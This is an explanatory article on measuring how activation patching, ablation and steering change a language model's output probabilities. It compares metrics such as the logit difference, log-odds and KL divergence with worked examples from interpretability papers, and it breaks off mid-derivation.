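# Measuring the causal effect of activation interventions on a language model's output distribution

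## What is an activation intervention, and what counts as its effect?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities layer by layer, and the arrays of numbers it produces along the way are called activations. An activation intervention changes some of these activations during the computation, without changing the trained weights, and the remaining layers then run on the altered values. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, use interventions to test whether some part of a model has a causal role in a behaviour. Others use them to change the behaviour. In both cases, the evidence that an intervention had an effect is a change in the next-token probabilities.

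### From activations to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each part of each layer adds its output to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer l as

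z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. The final vector is therefore a plain sum: the embedding of the input token plus everything that the layers added.

After the last layer the model rescales this vector to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit, written ℓ. Softmax turns logits into probabilities:

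p(y) = exp(ℓ_y) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

Suppose the vocabulary held only four tokens, "Rome", "Italy", "Paris" and "the", with logits 5, 2, 1 and 0 after the words "The Colosseum is in". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.930, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006. Entropy puts a number on how concentrated such a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

Sharp distributions have low entropy, and here the entropy is 0.31 nats. If all four tokens had equal logits, each would have probability 0.25 and the entropy would be log 4, or 1.39 nats.

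Because softmax is nonlinear, the same change to a token's logit can change its probability by different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris" raises its probability from 0.017 to 0.114 in the sharp case and from 0.25 to 0.71 in the flat case. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors added to a model to improve its reasoning, makes the same point about a vector added at the last layer, where the addition is the same everywhere but its effect depends on the existing logits.

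### Patching, ablation and steering

Let h be the activation under study, say the output of one attention head at one position, and read the arrow as "takes the value". Patching copies in an activation that the model computed on another prompt x′:

h(x) ← h(x′)

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a procedure in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation, such as an MLP output, with the saved one, and looks at the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". This is repeated for every site of interest. The choice of counterfactual prompt, here the Louvre sentence, determines which difference between the prompts the experiment tests. The Louvre sentence changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question fixed,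 while an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would change the language instead. For this reason, the benchmark *MIB* (2025) fixes in advance which counterfactual prompt goes with which input.

Ablation removes something. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, h ← 0. Mean ablation uses the average over a dataset, h ← h̄, and resample ablation uses the value from an unrelated prompt, which makes it a kind of patching. To remove a single direction and keep the rest of the vector, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along a unit vector u:

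h ← h − (h·u)u

Ablating a neuron can push its signal toward the opposite instead of removing it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied neurons that separate true statements from false ones, and they treat each ablation as a dose of the opposite signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about truth. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past the midpoint and past its value on the false statement, so an intervention meant to delete the signal "true" overshoots "false". Mean ablation sets the neuron near the midpoint on average but not for each pair, and resample ablation sets it to whatever value it has on the donor prompt. The dose therefore depends on the data, and the experimenter usually doesn't know how large it was.

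Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a number c:

h ← h + c·v

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) compute v by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love". They add v at a few token positions. According to *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), other methods often add the vector at every generated token. To compare two reported effects, a reader needs to know the site, positions and strength used for each.

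### Two runs on one context

The effect of an intervention is a comparison. Run the model on a context x and record the baseline distribution p. Run it again on the same x with the intervention and record q. In the notation of causal inference, do(h = h̃) means "set h to h̃, whatever it would otherwise have been", so that

p = model(x), q = model(x | do(h = h̃))

and the effect is whatever differs between them. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, builds each measurement in this way, running every test item once untouched and once altered.

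For a single prompt, this contrast is exact because a language model's forward pass is deterministic (apart from small numerical noise) and researchers can run it both with and without the intervention. This is rare in causal work; a doctor, for example, cannot both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time, and so has to estimate the missing outcome from other people. McGrath and colleagues remark that the usual difficulties of causal analysis are nearly reversed for language models, because researchers know the causal graph down to the individual parameters and can intervene on any node, but have little idea what most of the nodes mean.

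The measured effect is exact only for this prompt, this position and this replacement value. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing an activation on one prompt makes the model refuse, the researcher can say that the intervention would have caused refusal in that forward pass, but not yet that it would do so on other prompts or that the site is the refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues are generally wary of counterfactual claims about single prompts, but their concern is with interventions that nobody has run. Once the model has been run both with and without the intervention, the claim about that prompt is safe, but how far it generalises remains open.

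An intervention's effect on one prompt often does not generalise very far to other prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examines steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. For many behaviours, steering works on average but has a negligible effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on some samples. A claim about steering a behaviour therefore needs to be based on many prompts and to include the spread of effects as well as their mean.

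Averaging is not enough to support a claim about a concept. A vector made from "Love" minus "Hate" contains whatever else differs between those two prompts, and adding a vector of the same length in almost any direction might also disturb the output. Researchers need controls to rule out these explanations, and the most common control is a random direction of equal length.

### Total effect, direct effect and self-repair

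An altered activation can reach the output by two kinds of route. It changes the final sum in the residual stream, and so the logits, without any help. It also changes the input to later layers, which then produce different outputs of their own. The total effect on the logit of a token y includes both:

TE = ℓ_y(x | do(h = h̃)) − ℓ_y(x)

The direct effect holds every other component at its baseline value and counts only the first route. Because the residual stream is a sum, this is easy to compute for a component that adds to it at the final position. In *Successor Heads* (2023), researchers subtract a head's original output at the end of the model and add the ablated output in its place. With the normalisation scale σ also fixed at its baseline value,

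DE = w_y · (h̃ − h) / σ

where w_y is the unembedding row for y, including any learned scaling in the normalisation. The two effects can be far apart. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, since what those layers compute is mainly material for later ones.

The total effect (TE) of an ablation is often smaller in magnitude than its direct effect (DE), although one would expect the damage to spread. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as TE − DE. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, ablating it has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later computation has made up the rest, and self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

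In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, compensation after ablating a middle attention layer restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation also occurs in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where three attention heads contribute much of the model's prediction of "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, by only 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

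Researchers disagree about why this happens. Rushing and Nanda found that repair is partial and varies greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution, so that the ablation improves the prediction. They doubted that repair has a single explanation, but estimated that perhaps 30% of it comes from normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution to the logits grows.

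Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like a reaction to an ablation comes from interactions already present in the intact model. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron always adds −0.5 times whatever the first one contributes. Together they add 1.5 in the intact model. Ablating the first neuron removes both contributions, so the model loses 3 and regains 1.5. It appears to have repaired half the damage, even though the later neuron is following the same rule as before. On a true-or-false task in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded roughly in proportion to the size of the disturbance, and 52 of those 68 pushed against the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited. This doesn't strictly conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the two figures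 measure different quantities on different tasks. The newer account rests on one task, measured at one answer token, but it is simpler and also held at intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues had kept out of the fit.

On either account, a small output change after an ablation does not show that the component is unused. Examining the intact model more closely cannot always show whether it is used either. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can be identical in the intact model in their activations, their gradients and the effect of removing each alone. They propose measuring a component's ablation effect again after removing the components it might be backing up, and checking whether the effect has grown.

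### Fixed text and generated text

So far the context x has stayed fixed. Researchers can keep it fixed over a whole document with teacher forcing, which gives both runs the same tokens at every position, regardless of which token either run would have chosen. Each position then yields a p and a q for the same preceding text. If the intervention also acts at earlier positions, q includes the effects that attention carries forward from them.

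When the model generates text, the two runs have different contexts as soon as they pick different tokens. Later differences then combine the intervention's direct effect with the effects of the tokens already generated. Turner and colleagues measured the effect of a "weddings" vector in GPT-2 XL on both fixed and generated text, and no formula converts one result into the other. On fixed text, they recorded log-probabilities for about 500,000 tokens from existing web documents and found that the tokens that gained most were mostly related to weddings. On generated text, they counted completions that contained a wedding word, which made up over 90% with the vector at its best layer and about 2% without it.

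A change in probabilities at one position can have large effects on the text generated after it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* estimated how a last-layer vector changed each token's probability over 1,000 prompts. The largest increase was for the token "To", concentrated at the first generated position. Appending "To" to each prompt, without the vector, reproduced a substantial part of the vector's gain in accuracy. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues for measuring open-ended generations directly, partly because better reconstruction of a model's activations did not necessarily bring better reconstruction of its behaviour. Teacher forcing measures the effect on a distribution more cleanly, but generation is closer to what a user would see.

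Whichever text a researcher uses, a measure has to help show how much the output changed and whether it changed in the way claimed. In the earlier four-token vocabulary, suppose two patches both cut the probability of "Rome" from 0.93 to 0.60. The first moves nearly all of the difference to "Paris", while the second spreads it so that the three remaining tokens are equally likely. Only the first fits the claim that the patch replaced the landmark, but the probability of "Rome" is the same for both.

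Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, train an intervention to flip the model's answer, for example from "Italy" to "France" after "Rome is in", while leaving the probabilities of unrelated tokens unchanged. They check the second aim with the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In GPT-2 small, the interventions that flipped the answer most strongly on the training prompts tended to disturb other tokens more on new prompts.

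## How is a change in one chosen answer measured?

Many experiments concern a single answer. For example, a researcher who patches activations from the Louvre sentence into the Colosseum sentence mainly wants to know how the model's output for "Paris" changes. Researchers can measure this change on several scales, and the choice of scale can affect which of two interventions appears to have the larger effect.

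### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

Let y be the chosen answer, with probability p(y) in the baseline run and q(y) in the intervened run. The probability change is a plain subtraction:

q(y) − p(y)

The log-probability change measures relative change, so that a doubling counts the same wherever it starts:

log q(y) − log p(y)

A third scale uses odds, the probability of y divided by the probability of everything else. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.99 to odds of 99. The log-odds change is

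log[q(y) / (1 − q(y))] − log[p(y) / (1 − p(y))]

Softmax gives the odds a simple form: exp(ℓ_y) divided by the sum of the same exponential over all other tokens. If an intervention adds c to the logit of y and leaves the other logits alone, the odds grow by a factor of e^c and the log-odds rise by exactly c, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, prove. The other two scales depend on where the answer started. Here is what they give when an intervention adds 2 to the answer's logit:

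| Baseline probability | Intervened probability | Probability change | Log-probability change | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0073 | 0.0063 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.99986 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 2 |

For a nearly impossible answer, the probability hardly moves, while the log-probability follows the logit almost one for one. For a nearly certain answer, neither moves much. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. Its probability changes by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by about 0.01, but its log-odds change by 9.22, which is how far its logit has to rise if the others stay put. In the mirror case, a fall from 1% to 0.0001%, both logarithmic scales drop by about 9.2 and the probability again changes by less than a point. (Wang and colleagues print 0.00001% for the mirror case,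 which is a slip.)

Their experiment needed a scale that works for probabilities near both 0 and 1. They gave Llama-2 chat models, released in 2023, statements to complete, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", and forbade one word. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding some other word. They kept only prompts where the model gave the right answer a probability above 50% when that answer was allowed, so many answers' probabilities fell from near 1 to near 0. They then copied the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter model's 1,057 components, one at a time, from the run where the right answer was forbidden into the run where it was allowed, and measured only the direct effects. When they ranked the components by log-odds change, the top 35 together suppressed the answer as strongly as all 1,057. The components'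 separate log-odds changes added up to less than their joint effect, so even log-odds changes are only roughly additive.

Logarithmic scales can also exaggerate small changes in probability. An answer that goes from one in a billion to one in a million gains 6.9 nats, but a user who samples from the model will still almost never see it. The probability change is therefore the better measure of what users will see, while the log-odds change is better for measuring how hard a component pushes on the answer.

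### The logit difference

Log-odds compare the answer with the whole of the remaining vocabulary. The logit difference compares it with one rival, y′:

LD = ℓ_y − ℓ_y′ = log p(y) − log p(y′)

The two forms of the logit difference (LD) are equal because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, which cancels in their ratio. The effect of an intervention is the LD in the intervened run minus the LD in the baseline run. Like the log-odds, this measure does not flatten out when the answer is nearly certain or nearly impossible. A single logit is less reliable because adding 1 to every logit changes it but leaves the output probabilities the same.

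Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when they disagree. Their main reason is that the residual stream is a sum. In the Mary and John task, where the right answer is "Mary", a head that always lowers the logit of the repeated name, "John", by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour whatever the other components contribute, but its effect on Mary's probability depends on those contributions. The effects on the logit difference aren't perfectly additive, because normalisation rescales the sum and some components' outputs depend on the current logit difference.

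A well-chosen pair of answers also removes effects that the researcher doesn't care about. A head that promotes all names raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so it doesn't change the logit difference, but it would raise the probability of "Mary". Because the logit difference is continuous, it can detect a component that contributes a little without changing the model's top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare it with log-probability and probability on GPT-2 medium completing "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patched successive layers, the log-probability of the right answer levelled off after layer 17, and its probability jumped around that layer although the logit difference rose only modestly.

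Researchers often divide the logit difference by something to make it comparable across prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patch activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, where the information needed for the answer is missing or changed. The baseline run is therefore the corrupted one, and their normalised effect is

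(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Another form, the fractional logit-difference decrease, divides by the baseline value alone:

1 − LD_intervened / LD_baseline

These percentages can differ for the same patch. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on one prompt and −3 on its counterfactual, and a patch from the second brings the first to 0. The patch has covered half the distance between the two prompts, so normalising by that distance gives 50%, while the fractional decrease is 100%. Both percentages become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, as it is for prompts where the model barely prefers either answer.

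### Why two measures can point to different tokens

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of measure matters when researchers try to find where a model recalls facts. They used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted each prompt in two ways. Symmetric token replacement swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, so the Eiffel Tower becomes the Colosseum. Gaussian noising keeps the words but adds large random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. In each case, they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token position and measured the effect on the right answer. They repeated this across layers and positions.

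Zhang and Nanda then summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last token of the subject by the total at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the last subject token matters more when the effect is measured in probability, but the middle tokens matter more when it is measured in logit difference. Meng and colleagues, who used noise and measured probability, had proposed in 2022 that models process facts at the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda's result does not refute that proposal, but it makes the effects look less concentrated at that token than probabilities alone suggest. They found the same gap between measures in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

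Zhang and Nanda don't give a mechanism for these ratios, but softmax is a likely one. While the answer is still unlikely, its probability grows roughly exponentially with its logit, so one large push raises the probability more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.01 in the corrupted run. At the last subject token, restoring one window of layers adds 3 to its logit and restoring any other window adds nothing. At the middle tokens, restoring each of six windows adds 0.5. If the rival answer's logit stays fixed, the total effects in logit difference are equal. In probability, the single large push adds 0.159 and the six small ones add 0.038 in total, a ratio of about 4. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching plots in probability look too sharp, exaggerating effects near a threshold and suppressing the others.

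A second cause may be that some patches lower the logit of "Rome" without changing the logit of "Paris". Such a patch increases the logit difference by the full amount of the drop, but it raises the probability of "Paris" only by the share that moves there from "Rome", which may be very little if other tokens are also competing. If restoring the middle tokens mostly lowers the logit of the wrong answer, those tokens will score higher on logit difference than on probability. The published ratios are not enough to separate the two causes.

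Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide the effect of a harmful head. In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", the probability of the original right answer averaged 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, so probability missed it, while the logit difference detected both. Under a harsher corruption that replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the right answer started at 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both heads.

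### What the logit difference leaves out

The logit difference contains no information about any token outside the chosen pair. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 and "Rome" 0.3, and a steering vector cuts these to 0.0006 and 0.0003 by shifting probability to tokens related to weddings. The logit difference is log 2 before and after, so the measured effect is zero, whereas the log-odds of "Paris" fall from 0.4 to −7.4.

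Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the model. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer usually has a high probability. A patch that disrupts the computation and flattens the output distribution removes the wrong answer's lead, so the logit difference rises. As an extreme example, suppose "Rome" starts with a probability of 0.93 and "Paris" with 0.017, which gives a logit difference of about −4 for "Paris" over "Rome". If a patch then makes all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely, the logit difference rises to 0. That counts as half of a full restoration if the clean value is 4, even though the probability of "Paris" has fallen from 0.017 to 0.00002.

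They address this by checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately. In this example, the log-probability of "Paris" falls by 6.7, which reveals the damage. The log-odds would also reveal it, but they include effects that the pair was chosen to exclude, such as the effect of a head that promotes every name.

### Accuracy and the share of predictions flipped

The coarsest measure is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's most probable answer is the right one. When the aim is to change the answer, researchers count the share of predictions that flip to the intended alternative. Both measures register an effect only when the most probable answer changes, so they miss an intervention that greatly reduces the right answer's lead without eliminating it, yet fully count a slight shift that reverses a near tie.

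Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report both the fractional logit-difference decrease and the share of predictions flipped. They worked with GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, where the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the repeated name by 3.5 on average. To make the model give the repeated name, they patched single directions in the activations between prompts that differed only in which of the two names came first. A direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of predictions. Applied to the average logit difference, that reduction lowers the odds in favor of the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6:1, a considerable change that hardly shows in the share of predictions flipped.

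Makelov and colleagues prefer measuring the change in logit difference to counting flipped predictions, because several components often carry the same signal. If intervening on any one of three components removes half of the logit difference, each intervention alone flips almost no predictions, but all three together would reverse them.

The fractional decrease can also be misleading, because its average can exceed 100% when fewer than half of the predictions flip. A second direction, in the residual stream, had an average decrease of 111.5% but flipped only 45.1% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues read values above 100% as a sign that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not, but this result of theirs doesn't support that reading. Very large decreases on a minority of prompts can push the average above 100%, and a third token can be the top prediction even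 when the repeated name has become more likely than the right one.

A large decrease also does not show that the model normally uses the direction. Patching the whole layer-8 MLP, which contains the first direction, increased the logit difference by 8% instead of decreasing it, and flipped no answers. The 46.7% decrease came from combining a part of the activation that varies between prompts but cannot affect the output with a part that can affect the output but normally hardly varies. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part that cannot affect the output, the decrease fell to 13.5%.

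For generated text, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measures both how often the text shows the intended topic and the probability of tokens related to it. That probability can rise even when sampling never picks one of those tokens.

### When the answer is only a label

A logit difference compares two tokens, but researchers usually use it to make claims about what the tokens stand for. In a multiple-choice test, the tokens may be "A" and "C", and a vector that raises the logit of "C" relative to "A" might represent the judgement that "C" stands for or only a preference for the letter. If the researcher uses the same letter for each answer when building and testing the vector, the logit difference will be the same in either case.

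Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separate a vector's effect on the answer's meaning from its effect on the letter by changing only the labels. Their main dataset, NormBank, classes behaviours in a social setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering vectors from pairs of contexts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, by averaging the difference in activations just before the answer. They then froze the vector, its layer, its position and its strength, and tested it on new items under all six assignments of the letters. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that encodes "expected" should make A more likely, while one that encodes the letter C should make C more likely.

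They ran this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They measured the change in the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the answer being steered away from, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length. For single-letter answers, the change in log-probability difference is the change in logit difference. Under the original labels, the gain was 4.63. Under each of the five new assignments, the old letters gained more (3.00 to 4.13) than the intended meaning (−0.97 to 2.18). In the example above, the old letters gained 3.00 and the intended judgement lost 0.33.

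Letters also have fixed places in a list, so Gao and colleagues varied the row order and replaced A, B, C with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. In all four models, the effect followed the label's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) more than its row. The effect was weaker with the new symbols. For Mistral it dropped from 4.68 with A, B, C to 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with numbers, so much of it depended on the particular letters. Qwen was an exception in this larger test because its effect was larger for the meaning (2.20) than for the label (1.55).

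Gao and colleagues isolated the directions that most directly change the logits of the option letters. These directions held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but reproduced 96.3% of its label effect. Building the vector at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, removed 98.3% of the label effect, but it also reduced the already small effect on the intended judgement.

The result does not hold for every task. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the old labels again outweighed the meaning under all five new assignments when averaged over models, although Qwen showed the opposite. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the meaning outweighed the label under all five. The Social Chemistry vectors also acted at different layers and strengths in most of the models, so the task may not be the only reason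 for the different result.

Averaging vectors built under all six assignments partly fixes the problem. At the same length as the original vector, the averaged vector reduced the advantage of label over meaning in every model, and the label stayed slightly ahead only in Mistral. The gain under the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the model answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" rose from 2.85 to 3.91. A researcher who tested only with the original letters would therefore have wrongly preferred the original vector.

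Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors on two Llama-2 chat models with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Three language models scored the open answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice margin by 3.76 in the larger model and 2.80 in the smaller one, but refusal in open answers did not increase (−0.13 on average, with an interval that includes zero). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48 but raised sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) in open answers by 1.11.

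## How is a change in the whole output distribution measured?

Researchers compare p and q over every token when they want to detect side effects that the logit difference misses, or when they have no particular answer in mind. They usually use a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. The common divergences weight tokens differently, so the choice of divergence can change which of two interventions appears to have the larger effect.

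### Four measures of the same change

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the baseline to the intervened distribution is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) [log p(y) − log q(y)]

Imagine drawing tokens from the baseline distribution and noting how far the intervention lowered the log-probability of each one. KL(p‖q) is the average of those drops. The other direction averages how far the intervention raised the log-probability of tokens drawn from the intervened distribution:

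KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) [log q(y) − log p(y)]

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

*On a divergence-based prior analysis of stick-breaking processes* (2023) gives an equivalent definition: the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. For next tokens, an event is a set of tokens, such as all city names.

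Suppose there are only two tokens, and an intervention changes their probabilities from p = (0.9, 0.1) to q = (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.7, 0.3), and

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

KL(q‖p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

JS(p, q) = ½(0.116) + ½(0.087) = 0.102

TV(p, q) = ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4

| Measure | Value here | Symmetric? | Range | What it weights most |
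|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.368 | No | 0 to infinity | Tokens that were likely and became much less likely |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.511 | No | 0 to infinity | Tokens that were unlikely and became likely |
| JS | 0.102 | Yes | 0 to log 2 (0.693) | Large shifts of probability, with a limit on how much extreme ratios add |
| TV | 0.4 | Yes | 0 to 1 | Absolute changes only |

Some papers define total variation without the factor of one half. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012) uses this definition, under which the maximum is 2 and the example has a total variation of 0.8.

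Because KL depends on ratios, differences between tiny probabilities can change it substantially. Suppose an intervention lowers a token's probability from 0.01 to one in a million, and the other tokens' probabilities rise proportionally to make up the difference. KL(p‖q) is then 0.082. If the token's probability falls to one in a trillion instead, KL(p‖q) is 0.220, although nobody sampling from the model would notice the difference. JS is about 0.0035 and TV about 0.01 in both cases.

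KL(p‖q) is infinite if q assigns zero probability to a token that p can produce. Softmax doesn't produce exact zeros, but top-p sampling does, because it keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set total probability. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared such truncated distributions from a model before and after reinforcement learning. The team chose JS because it is symmetric, has an upper limit and remains defined when one distribution contains tokens that the other lacks. Because of the upper limit, JS can hardly grow once p and q barely overlap, so it no longer distinguishes a strong intervention from a stronger one.

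### Why the direction matters

Suppose a steering vector raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.3 and scales all the others down in proportion. KL(p‖q) is 0.356, because it averages over the baseline p, where that token has almost no weight. KL(q‖p) is 2.15. For the reverse intervention, an ablation that lowers a token from 0.3 to 0.0001, the two KL values swap, while JS (0.117) and TV (0.30) stay the same.

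If a paper reports "a KL divergence of 2.15" without the direction, a reader can't tell whether the intervention introduced a new token or suppressed an old one. Identical effects could also look six times as large in one paper as in another that used the opposite direction. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on training generative models, gives the general reason, which is that regions with low probability under the averaging distribution contribute little to the divergence. KL(p‖q) is therefore the more natural check on whether an intervention preserved what the model would have produced anyway, and KL(q‖p) is better at detecting outputs that the model would not have produced.

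A paper that reports a KL divergence should state which distribution the average runs over and which logarithm it uses. The terms "forward" and "reverse" aren't enough to identify the distribution. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) explains that they refer to the order of the arguments when q is being trained and p is fixed, which doesn't describe an experiment without training. The formula can also mislead. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) writes KL(p‖q), but its p is the altered model and its q the original. The logarithm sets the unit, and 0.368 nats is the same divergence as 0.531 bits.

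### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality connects KL to total variation:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

In the two-token example, the right-hand side is 0.429 and the actual total variation is 0.4. The inequality also holds with KL(q‖p), where it gives the looser limit of 0.505. Its practical use is to turn a small KL into a promise about probabilities. If KL is 0.0002 nats, no set of tokens, however chosen, gained or lost more than 0.01 in total probability. (According to Berend and colleagues, the name is a bit of a misattribution, because Csiszár and Kullback obtained the explicit form in 1967.)

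The promise is empty once KL reaches 2 nats, where the limit is 1. For large effects, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is better:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(p‖q)))

Pinsker's limit is the tighter of the two limits when KL is below 1.594 nats (*On f-Divergences*, 2018). Total variation gives no general upper limit on KL. KL can keep growing while total variation is tiny, as in the example of the token whose probability fell to one in a trillion.

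KL also shrinks faster than total variation as interventions get weaker. When p and q are close,

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ_y (q(y) − p(y))² / p(y)

so halving a small change divides KL by about four. Moving two tokens from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.501, 0.499) gives a TV of 0.001 but a KL of only 0.000002. A computer has to obtain that result by adding −0.000999 and 0.001001, and a small rounding error in either term can swamp it. Amos avoids this cancellation by adding q(y) − p(y) to each term of the sum. These additions total zero, because both distributions sum to one, and they make every term non-negative:

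KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) [e^(s_y) − 1 − s_y], where s_y = log q(y) − log p(y)

Amos computes s from differences between the logits, to avoid subtracting already rounded log-probabilities. This method is only for nearly equal distributions, since its intermediate values can overflow for others. It also can't recover a difference that was lost when the logits themselves were rounded. Such losses are more likely in the low-precision formats that many researchers use to run models. A true KL divergence is never negative, so a negative result from a full sum over the vocabulary indicates numerical error.

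### How much of the change concerns the answer?

A single KL value does not say which tokens changed. The chain rule of probability makes it possible to separate the tokens that matter for a claim from the rest. Let A be the set of answer tokens, such as "Rome" and "Paris", and let p_A and q_A be their total probability before and after the intervention. Write p(y|A) = p(y)/p_A for a token's share of that total. For each answer token, the log ratio then has two parts:

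log[p(y)/q(y)] = log(p_A/q_A) + log[p(y|A)/q(y|A)]

Multiplying by p(y) and summing over the answer tokens gives

p_A log(p_A/q_A) + p_A K_A

where K_A is the KL divergence between the answer tokens' shares before and after. The remaining tokens, R, give the same expression with 1 − p_A, 1 − q_A and K_R. The two terms that contain only total probabilities combine into K_M, the KL divergence for the simple question of whether the next token is an answer token at all:

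K_M = p_A log(p_A/q_A) + (1 − p_A) log[(1 − p_A)/(1 − q_A)]

The whole divergence is therefore

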